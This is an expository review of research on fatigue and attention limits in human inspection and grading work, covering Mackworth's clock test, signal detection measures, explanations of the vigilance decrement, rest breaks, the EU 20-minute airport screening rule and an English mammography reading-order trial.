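# Fatigue and Attention Limits in Human Evaluation and Review Work

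## The half-hour figure and how attention is measured

Evaluation and review work means judging one item after another. Security officers do it with X-ray images of bags, radiologists with mammograms, programmers with their colleagues' code, examiners with exam scripts, and annotators with pairs of answers from a language model. Anyone who organises such work has to estimate how long a person can continue before their judgements change, for example by becoming less accurate, faster or more alike.

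Researchers use "time on task" to mean the time, or the number of items, since a person's last real break. It is easier to record than fatigue, which an observer has to infer from behaviour or from what the worker reports. Factors such as practice or a run of difficult items can also shift the verdicts during a session. The most often quoted limit for this kind of work is half an hour, a figure that goes back to wartime research on radar operators.

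### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, the observers were extensively trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. Radar operators on air defence duty had the same trouble. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, recounts that human attention was suspected only after a thorough check found no fault in the equipment.

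The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he set out to find the best length of shift for an airborne radar operator. Prolonged watch-keeping was one of the subjects of the applied psychology unit that the Medical Research Council founded early in 1944, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*.

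In Mackworth's test, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. (Both could be right if all the double jumps in each half-hour fell within 20 minutes.) By either count, no more than about 1% of the steps were targets. The share of items that are targets is called the prevalence. When it is this low, plain accuracy is a useless score, because a watcher who never reported anything would be right on about 99% of the steps.

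Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Two more groups watched for two hours with something extra to attend to. One had to listen for a telephone message, which came only once, after an hour, and urged them to try harder. The other had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should expect more signals.

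Shalev reports that misses rose sharply after the first half-hour and stayed high. People who rested for half an hour recovered completely. The first of the two extra groups did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone message, but their detection improved sharply when it arrived. The danger zone made no difference.

The National Academies chapter reports that detection among Mackworth's watchers fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found larger losses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review of the field, reproduces three early curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85% to about 75%. The other two start around 70% and finish just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. Ten points in the first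 half-hour is therefore a fair figure for Mackworth's watchers, but the size of the drop varies between studies.

This work led to the advice to limit a watch to 30 minutes. The results favour two half-hours with a rest between them over an unbroken stretch. But none of these groups rested after 20 or 45 minutes, so the clock test could not show that 30 minutes was the best limit.

### The shape of the decline

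The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare targets as time on task grows. It is probably associated with the half-hour mark partly because experimenters commonly reported the percentage of signals detected in each 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, objected that such long scoring periods hide the steepest part of the curve. Experimenters had little choice but to use long periods because signals were rare. If 12 signals appear in half an hour, a five-minute period contains about two, and the percentage detected can only be 0, 50 or 100.

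Averaging scores over half-hours can hide when performance declines and by how much. Suppose a watcher detects 90% of signals at first, and the rate falls towards 80%, closing half the remaining gap every 15 minutes. The averages for four successive half-hours are then 85.4%, 81.4%, 80.3% and 80.1%. The watcher's performance fell fastest in the opening minutes, with no sudden change at minute 30, but the averages make it look as if performance dropped after the first half-hour and then roughly held. They also make a ten-point loss look like one of about five points. Mackworth found a clear fall after the first half-hour and a gentle one afterwards, which is the pattern this kind of smooth decline would produce.

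Teichner tried to recover the curve itself by pooling 37 studies from 1950 to 1971, all with simple visual signals. Plotted together, the results looked like a random scatter. Sorting the studies by how well people detected the signals at the start helped, while sorting them by signal rate or signal length made little difference. Few experimenters had measured starting detection properly, so Teichner took the best score from each study's first 30 minutes as its starting level, grouped the studies in bands of ten points, and drew a line through each band by eye.

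The lines had similar shapes. On average, people lost about ten percentage points. Half of that loss came in the first 15 minutes, nearly all of it by about 35 minutes, and the rest within the hour. The National Academies chapter reports that in Teichner's better-known 1974 summary, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

These numbers are softer than they look. Picking the best early score as the baseline means that later scores will tend to fall below it through chance alone, so some of the ten points may not be a real loss. Teichner conceded that the starting levels were "undoubtedly in large error". The average also covers a wide spread, since roughly as many experiments lost less than ten points as lost more. The worst losses came from tasks in which the eye had to keep moving or readjusting, for instance to follow a clock hand,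 and Teichner put the extra down to tired eyes. Mackworth's clock is a task of that sort. And although the whole subject began with radar, Teichner found only two usable sets of data from simulated radar, neither of which showed any decline with time. (In one of the two, people were detecting fewer than four targets in ten to begin with.)

Still, a large number of experiments have found the same general pattern, in which performance drops steeply at first and then levels off. By Teichner's timing, a watcher who stops after 30 minutes has already undergone most of the decline that would occur over two hours. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes, according to the National Academies chapter. A half-hour limit is therefore useful for bringing the next rest forward, but it comes too late to prevent the decline.

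### Hits, false alarms and agreement

Most of the early experimenters counted only the signals that people caught. That leaves out half of the record, because a judge can catch more targets simply by saying "yes" more often. Two rates are needed:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the judge reports. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that the judge wrongly reports as targets.

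Signal detection theory combines the two. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained it to vigilance researchers at a symposium in 1961, and *The vigilance decrement* traces its spread through the field from there. The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is a target. The evidence varies around a low average for non-targets and a higher one for targets, and the two bell curves overlap. The judge sets a cut-off and says "yes" to anything above it.

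A judge can therefore do worse for two separate reasons. The curves may move closer together, so that targets and non-targets become harder to tell apart. Or the curves may stay where they are while the judge moves the cut-off up and demands more evidence. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the distance between the curves. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

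d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 85% gives 1.04 and 5% gives −1.64. These formulas assume the two curves are equally wide. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a more cautious judge, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

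Take a judge whose hit rate falls from 85% to 73% over a session, while the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%:

| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 85% | 73% |
| False alarm rate, F | 5% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −2.05 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| Criterion, c | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Because d′ has hardly moved, the judge still tells targets from non-targets about as well as before but has become more reluctant to say "yes". Hits alone would suggest that the judge's eyes or attention had failed, which is a different problem and may need a different remedy. According to the National Academies chapter, a substantial number of studies have found that the vigilance decrement is often a shift toward caution of this kind. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a more cautious criterion, but in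 the same year J. F. Mackworth (not the inventor of the clock test) and Taylor reported that d′ itself fell. Researchers still disagree about it.

d′ becomes unstable when false alarms are rare. Suppose that the late figures in the table came from 100 non-targets, two of which the judge wrongly reported. One false alarm fewer would have put d′ at 2.94, and one more would have put it at 2.49, so a single response would have turned "no change" into a clear improvement or a clear decline. With no false alarms, the formula gives no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. Teichner thought the problem serious enough to leave these measures out of the pooled analysis. Anyone who wants to use them on real inspection work therefore needs a great many non-targets as well as a decent number of targets.

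Hits and false alarms also require somebody to know the right answers. Often nobody does, and the best available check is whether two people agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If two annotators agree on 90% of items and each flags 10% of the items as harmful, then by chance they would both flag an item 1% of the time and both pass it 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. If each had flagged half the items, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappa can therefore fall during a session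 just because the later items contain fewer targets. It can also stay high while both annotators drift in the same direction.

### Watching, searching and grading

How well the half-hour figure applies to other work depends on how closely that work resembles the clock test. *Effects of Vigilance Decrement on the Recognition of Embedded Figures* (Daniel, 1971) quotes McGrath's 1963 list of ten conditions for a vigilance task. Among other things, signals must be infrequent and irregular, and non-signals must far outnumber them. The closer the ratio comes to one to one, the less the task involves vigilance. The work must also be long and continuous, and the observer's actions must not affect when signals occur.

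Watching for rare events, as radar operators and Mackworth's volunteers did, meets all of these conditions. The watcher cannot control when events occur or go back to a signal that was missed.

In self-paced search, the item remains available until the person has finished with it. A programmer reading a code change or a radiologist reading a mammogram is also looking for something rare, but can look twice. When their attention flags, they may take longer instead of missing more, or they may hurry and miss things, so an evaluator has to record the time spent on each item as well as the errors. Teichner excluded experiments in which people searched freely for a target, so the 15-minute and 35-minute figures do not cover this sort of work.

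Adams's experiments suggest that it matters a lot whether a signal stays in view. In one, people watched a simulated air defence display with six aircraft symbols for three hours. Occasionally a letter G changed to an F and stayed that way for up to 20 seconds. The watchers caught virtually every change, so Adams had to measure how quickly they responded. Response times lengthened slightly but reliably over the three hours. From a series of such studies, Adams concluded that in complex displays of this type the decrement was "probably of little practical consequence for most systems". Complexity alone does not explain this, because the National Academies chapter also describes an experiment by Jerison in which people monitored three displays at once and the decline was visible from the first signal.

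Grading differs from both because every item gets an answer, so there is no long wait for a rare target. Examiners mark each script, and annotators rate each response or pick the better of two. If time on task has an effect, it is more likely to appear as haste, a drift in standards, or the same middling mark given repeatedly. A hit rate can't capture these effects unless some of the items have known answers. When annotators compare two model answers shown in random order, the first should be the better one about half the time. By McGrath's conditions, a task has least to do with vigilance at this one-to-one ratio.

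## Why detection falls with time on task, and what a break restores

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the vigilance decrement, which imply different remedies. If attention is a limited supply that gets used up, people need rest. If people stop trying because the work no longer seems worth the effort, showing them their scores might help as much as a break. And if they have learned that targets are rare and now want more evidence before they say "yes", they may not be tired.

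### A drained supply or a wandering mind

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and other psychologists support resource theory, which holds that vigilance tasks use up mental resources faster than people can replace them. If it is right, detection should fall faster on harder tasks, the work should feel demanding, and rest should be the best cure.

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues took the opposite view, that such tasks are too undemanding. They argued that after enough repetition, a watcher responds by routine and attention drifts, a state they called mindlessness. To encourage it, they reversed the usual test, so that people pressed a key for every ordinary item and held back only for a target. People who reported many everyday slips of attention did worse on this test.

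*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) compared the two kinds of test. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as factory inspectors. Every three seconds they saw a new "part", shown as a row of three dots. In the 5% of parts that were faulty, one outer dot was too far from the centre. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts and half for good ones. Afterwards, each student rated either the workload or their own stress. If pressing for every good part made people mindless, the students who did so should have found the work lighter than the others did.

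In fact the two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, near the top of the scale. Both were more distressed than students who had sorted playing cards, and both worried more about their performance after the watch than before it. It is hard to call these people mindless. (The card sorters worked for only four minutes, though, so that comparison cannot separate the kind of work from its length.)

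But the ratings do not show that a drained supply caused the misses. The two groups reported the same workload, yet the hit rate fell further among those who pressed for faulty parts. Both groups also felt less engaged than the card sorters, as expected if their attention had wandered. Only 16 people per group filled in each questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

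Pupil measurements don't distinguish drained attention from diverted attention either. Pupils widen briefly when someone notices something relevant to the task. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) had 28 students watch four rotating patterns for 30 minutes and found that this response shrank as detection got worse. Pupil size before each target showed no consistent link with performance. That counts against general drowsiness as the whole explanation, but either drained or diverted attention could weaken the response to targets.

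Resource theory is easy to confuse with ego depletion, the claim that any act of self-control drains a single general store of willpower. Ego depletion has done badly in large replications. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) pooled 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) found an effect of 0.06 with about 3,500 people. Ego depletion therefore lends resource theory very little support, but its failure does not refute resource theory. As *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) points out, the resources in resource theory are the specific mental processes that a task uses, such as spatial memory, and not willpower.

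### Effort that goes elsewhere

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because it keeps people from doing other things. As a dull task goes on, alternatives such as daydreaming become more appealing, and people shift some of their attention to them. On this account, people could keep up their performance if they had a reason to, because no mental resource has run out.

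Kurzban's account would explain why a telephone message was enough to revive Mackworth's watchers without a rest.

Feedback is a more direct test because telling people their score gives them no extra rest. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) argue in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that if resources simply drain, feedback might raise performance throughout but should not flatten the decline. Their students watched characters flash up about once a second and pressed a key for each zero. After every 90 characters they had a ten-second pause, during which some saw their accuracy on those 90 and the others saw only a countdown.

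In the first experiment, 595 students worked for nine minutes, and d′ fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly at all with it. (The standard deviation is that of the individual students' changes in d′.) Part of the difference came from an early jump in d′ in the feedback group. Counting from the second block, the declines were 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In the second experiment, 99 students worked for 18 minutes, and d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it. A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback.

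Robison and colleagues suggest that the third group was already monitoring itself well. Those students scored higher on reasoning tests, and across the first and third experiments feedback helped low scorers most. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for the pattern only after the third experiment failed, and the universities may differ in other ways. Students with and without feedback also reported the same motivation. The first two experiments are hard to explain with a simple version of resource theory, but they do not show that people were weighing the task against more attractive alternatives.

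### Learning how rare targets are

A watcher may start by expecting more targets than there are. Suppose 5 items in every 100 are targets and the watcher at first reports 8. With experience, the watcher learns that this is too many and cuts back to about 5. Some of the dropped reports would have been false alarms, but others would have been hits, so detection falls even if the watcher is as alert as before.

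Craig tested this idea in 1978 against 30 published studies. According to *The vigilance decrement*, people in those studies tended to report too many targets at first, then fewer, moving closer to the true number. Craig concluded that this adjustment was a major reason for the stricter criterion, and so for the drop in hits.

Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment supports the same conclusion. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows that were targets ranged from 2% to 36%. The criterion rose over the session, and rose more when targets were rare, while d′ did not change.

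By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed dozens of such analyses. In almost all of them, a stricter criterion explained at least part of the drop in hits, and often all of it. When d′ fell reliably, it fell by about 20%.

### When discrimination itself falls

People's learning how common signals are cannot explain every decline. In J. F. Mackworth and Taylor's 1963 experiments, d′ fell even when people knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell when they had to choose between alternatives, a task in which reluctance to say "yes" made no difference.

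In 1979, Parasuraman tested which tasks have this effect. In the first of two experiments, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect the ones with a tone inside, so they could judge each burst on its own. Others heard tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had to remember the standard and heard the sounds at the fast rate. In the second experiment, which used lights, d′ also fell only when people had to rely on memory.

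Later evidence only partly supported Parasuraman's rule. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ or a similar measure fell in most of them. The average effect size was 0.73, which is the change from the first period to the last divided by a measure of random variation within the study. For changes in brightness or loudness, the losses were steepest when people had to remember a standard and events came fast, as the rule predicts. With letters, digits and other symbols, a faster rate made the loss worse when people did not have to remember a standard. The rule therefore may not apply to reading work.

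Researchers also dispute whether many of these losses are real. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that if people make almost no false alarms to begin with, the false alarm rate has no room to fall. Only the hits drop, so the formula gives a lower value for discrimination even if people can discriminate as well as before.

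Suppose a judge's true d′ stays at 3.0 while the criterion rises from 0.9 to 1.3. The hit rate falls from 73% to 58%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.8% to 0.3%. In blocks of 75 non-targets, the judge will most likely make no false alarms either early or late. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers often substitute a small value such as 1%. The calculated d′ then drops from 2.93 to 2.53, although the judge can tell targets from non-targets as well as before. The calculated criterion also rises by only half the true amount.

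Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this case in 2016 with an experiment in which people looked for words naming four-legged animals. Ordinary non-targets were names of objects, which hardly anyone mistook for targets. For one group, the researchers added decoys to draw more false alarms. These were names of other animals, and they appeared as often as targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets and decoys only, the criterion still rose but d′ no longer fell. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument ignored much of the older evidence. Their objection has some merit, because most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced many false alarms.

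In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried to separate the possible causes by varying the strength of the signals. Someone who misses even an obvious signal has probably stopped attending for a moment, rather than become more cautious or worse at discriminating. They found that these lapses increased over time, along with a stricter criterion and some loss of discrimination. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, the apparent loss of discrimination turned out to be lapses.

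In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues required people to judge every image as short or long. About one image in ten was long. Within blocks of roughly five minutes, the criterion rose and d′ did not reliably change. People also left more images unanswered as time went on, but this did not account for the rise in criterion. Annotators likewise have to answer every item, although few work that fast.

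A rising criterion is therefore the most consistent finding. But Robison and colleagues found in their 18-minute experiment that hits fell while false alarms rose slightly. Neither a stricter criterion nor a false alarm rate stuck near zero can produce that combination, so discrimination does sometimes get worse.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

The National Academies chapter on vigilance reviews decades of experiments on how task conditions affect detection. Some conditions change how fast detection falls, and others mainly change its overall level.

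| Condition | What experimenters found |
|---|---|
| Event rate | When items come faster, people detect fewer targets and the decline is steeper, even at the same prevalence. |
| Irregular timing | People do worse when they cannot predict the next item, probably because they cannot rest in the gaps. |
| Target salience | Louder, brighter or longer signals raise detection, and stronger signals also make it steadier. Extra duration stops helping at about four seconds. |
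| Prevalence | People detect common targets more often and more quickly. Those who train with common targets keep some of this advantage when targets become rare. |
| Feedback | Training with feedback improves later detection. |
| Practice | With enough practice, some tasks become automatic and detection stays stable. |

The last row is based on a 1981 experiment in which Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials, until they could respond to the targets quickly and with little effort. Detection then declined over time only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention. This is encouraging for inspectors who always look for the same thing, but less obviously useful to a code reviewer or an annotator, whose next problem may look nothing like the last.

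Making a task more complex has no consistent effect on the decline in detection. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours on the air defence display with six aircraft symbols. They found the same on displays with up to 36 sources, although people still missed some signals. Warm and colleagues later found a similar benefit when they made the task more mentally demanding, but Loeb and colleagues showed that beyond a fairly low level of difficulty, performance got worse and the decline returned.

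A busier task may hold people's attention for longer, but only until they can no longer keep up. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, a US Federal Aviation Administration study, reports such a limit on a simulated radar screen. People showed no decline at the two lower numbers of aircraft, but with 16 on the screen they took longer to notice signals as time went on, mainly because very slow responses became more common.

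### What a break restores

Half-hour rests restored Mackworth's watchers, but few employers could match them. Later experimenters tried much shorter breaks. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted a clock-watching task for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced the decline. Ten seconds may be too short, since the students in Robison and colleagues' experiments paused that long about every minute and a half, and without feedback their performance still fell.

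Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that people need a moment away from the goal more than they need rest. They thought that constant repetition makes the goal fade and that setting it aside briefly brings it back. They gave 84 people a long visual task and asked some of them to remember a few digits. One group had to respond to those digits twice during the task, and only that group kept up its performance. The result became a popular argument for brief mental breaks. Helton and Russell challenged it a year later in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*.

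Their 2015 experiments compared rest with a change of task. People watched for ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. In the first experiment, with 266 students, the rest or change of task lasted a little under two minutes. Students' ability to tell these ovals from the others improved after a rest, but it fell as much in those who switched to searching for letters as in those who kept watching the ovals.

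The second experiment had 521 students and added two kinds of interruption, a memory test for letters and a memory test for the positions of dots. The table gives the change from just before the interruption to just after it. Helton and Russell measured discrimination with A′, an alternative to d′ that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

| Interruption | People | Change in A′ (95% interval) | Change in response time |
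|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | +0.053 (0.034 to 0.072) | 12 ms faster |
| Letter memory | 96 | +0.024 (−0.001 to 0.049) | 4 ms slower |
| Letter search | 95 | +0.004 (−0.019 to 0.027) | 25 ms slower |
| Dot memory | 91 | −0.011 (−0.035 to 0.013) | 18 ms slower |
| No interruption | 109 | −0.043 (−0.065 to −0.020) | 41 ms slower |

Rest brought people back to about the level at which they had started. The tasks least like the oval task did the least harm, which is the order that resource theory predicts. If putting the goal aside were enough, all the changes of task should have worked about as well as rest. (The comparison with Ariga and Lleras is not exact, since their interruptions were momentary and these lasted nearly two minutes.)

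The whole session took only about seven minutes, so it cannot show what a two-minute rest would do after an hour's work. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues also show that A′ can fall just because the criterion moves away from neutral, so some of the apparent gains or losses in discrimination may be changes in caution.

Regular breaks did not prevent a decline in accuracy on a longer and more realistic task. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) asked 25 students to decide 1,000 times whether two photographs showed the same person, as half the pairs did. The students had to rest for five minutes after every 200 pairs, with magazines to read. They became steadily worse at noticing when the photographs showed different people, and by the end they were right on little more than half of those pairs. d′ fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around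 the fourth. The students also worked faster, taking about 17 minutes over the first 200 pairs and less than 10 over the last 200.

People given enforced breaks did not differ reliably in accuracy from a group without them. In a second experiment, moving people to another room every 200 pairs didn't stop the decline either. With 25 people in a group, the researchers could have missed a small benefit. People also saw the same 200 pairs five times, so growing familiarity with the faces may have encouraged them to answer "same". Still, regular rests were not enough to keep accuracy steady in this task, where every item needed an answer and neither answer was rare.

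Pooled results are also modest. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more energetic and less tired after them, each by about 0.35 standard deviations. Performance improved by 0.16 standard deviations across 15 comparisons with 1,132 people, but this could have been due to chance. Longer breaks helped performance more. What people look at during a break may matter less, since *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which pictures of nature restored attention no better than the control conditions.

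The benefit of even a long break may not last. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022) reports that people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but that the gain had disappeared by the end of the session. An earlier study by Lim and Kwok found the same trade-off, with longer breaks restoring more performance but followed by a steeper decline. Testing people only in the first few minutes after a break will therefore tend to overstate its benefit for the rest of the session.

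## Tests of time limits in airport screening and mammography

Experiments with clock pointers and rows of dots don't establish what happens to people who inspect things for a living. Computer records from airports and breast screening centres can help answer this question because they include inspectors' decisions and when each was made. Researchers have also tested the legal time limit for airport screeners in the European Union.

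### The 20-minute rule at airports

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) provides that people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo. The regulation is still in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), which made 35 changes to it, did not change the limit.

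Screeners can spend the ten minutes searching bags by hand or helping passengers unpack instead of resting, although in Helton and Russell's experiments a change of task helped much less than a rest did. The reason for the 20-minute limit is unclear. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) could cite only a conversation with an airport security expert, who pointed to vigilance research and not to any work on X-ray images.

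Real bombs and guns are too rare at checkpoints to calculate a hit rate from. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of an ordinary bag. The screener decides as usual, and the software then reveals that the threat was fictional or that the screener missed it. This gives researchers a hit rate from real working conditions. It also gives screeners regular feedback, which slowed the decline in two of Robison and colleagues' three experiments. These airports may therefore see less of a decline than workplaces without such feedback.

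The 20-minute limit did not affect performance in a simulation. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), airport screeners inspected cabin baggage images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group, but the breaks did reduce distress. When one bag in eight contained a target, screeners raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, and they kept getting faster throughout the hour.

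The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally among targets and non-targets. In the same experiment's X-ray images, it varied about 1.7 times as much among targets, presumably because some weapons are obvious and others are well hidden. As a result, d′ rises when screeners raise their criterion, meaning they become more cautious about reporting a target. If a screener's false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2% purely through caution, the calculated d′ rises by about 0.16, so a steady d′ can hide a small loss of discrimination.

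### What happens when the lane is busy

Meuter and Lacherez found some support for the rule in 2016, using planted threats at a working airport and sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, the hit rate held steady when images came slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The steeper drop after 20 minutes is a fairly good argument for stopping then, but only in a busy lane.

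The 2023 field study allowed much longer sessions. The national aviation authority agreed on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security suffered. The researchers randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to two groups. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while the other kept to about 20. Everyone worked in a room away from the checkpoint. Over about four months, the 41 people who completed at least eight sessions inspected 436,512 images.

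| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Hit rate on planted threats | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically reliable. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell at high load (at least one standard deviation above the average number of images per minute) but did not reliably fall at low or average load. In the researchers' model, each standard deviation of extra time at high load cut the odds of catching a planted threat by about 19%, which would lower a hit rate of 86% by about three percentage points.

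Screeners also became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on. They may have demanded more evidence, searched less thoroughly, or both. The airport's records did not show which of the hand-searched bags were harmless, so the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate.

In an average session, screeners handled about seven images a minute and spent 3.6 seconds on each, so they were looking at a bag less than half the time. The EU limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. The busy sessions came closest to that condition, and detection did fall in them. The steady hit rates at ordinary load can help an airport plan its shifts, but they are a weak test of the limit.

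Buser and colleagues nevertheless suggested that airports might allow 30 to 40 minutes. They based this range on how long screeners worked and what they preferred, rather than on any point at which detection began to fall. The average session lasted about 35 minutes. The fifteen screeners who answered a survey said, on average, that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that 32 minutes was ideal. The researchers wanted other airports to repeat the study in remote rooms, and then at checkpoints, before anyone changed the limit. They also noted that only 15% of images came at high load, so few extra threats would be missed overall at this airport.

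A much larger dataset shows a decline even within 25 minutes. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted threats that 1,482 screeners saw over two years at a European airport, about a hundred times as many as the longer-session group saw in the field study. The same screeners worked at both the noisy checkpoint and a quiet remote room. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, but it fell with time on task at the same rate in both places. The decline was faster when the load was high.

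The fall was small, with each standard deviation of time on task lowering the odds of a hit by 2.6%. If the images were spread evenly over 20 minutes, that would mean a loss of about one percentage point from the first minute to the last, roughly what screeners gained by moving to the quiet room. As time on task increased, screeners spent less time on bags in which they missed a threat, but the time they took to find one hardly changed. They seem to have stopped searching sooner when a bag looked harmless. This airport's system did not record false alarms either, so Latscha and colleagues could not establish whether the screeners' criterion for reporting a threat had shifted.

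In the field study, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, load, date and time of day combined. Airports would probably catch more weapons by improving how they select and train screeners than by adjusting session length.

### The English mammography trial

England's breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two readers examine each woman's images, and either can propose to recall her for further tests. Readers work in batches, each usually made up of the images one machine took in a day. A batch of 40 women's images takes 20 to 30 minutes to read.

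Normally both readers work through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades, the women at the end get two tired readers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having the second reader work in the opposite order, so that every woman near either end of the batch would have at least one fairly fresh reader.

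The trial ran for a year at 46 centres and covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. Its 360 readers were radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went in reverse, only the first went in reverse, or only the second did. A reader given a reversed list therefore could not tell whether the other reader had the same order.

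Reversing the order had no detectable effect. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). The planners had hoped for an increase of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, which lies just outside that interval. Recall rates (4.14% against 4.17%) and disagreements between readers (3.43% against 3.48%) were also almost identical. In most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have masked a benefit, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

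This comparison is weak evidence against a vigilance decrement, because reversing the order would help very little even if readers did tire. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both will miss the same 4% of cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 6.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, both will miss the same 6% throughout. Reversal would therefore catch another 0.5% of cancers, or about one more per 20,000 women screened, which is too small a difference for even a trial of this size to detect.

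The change within batches is more informative. In an analysis added after the trial, the first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). A fall in hit rate from 80% to 70% would have given a ratio of about 0.88, so a large decline within the first half-hour looks unlikely.

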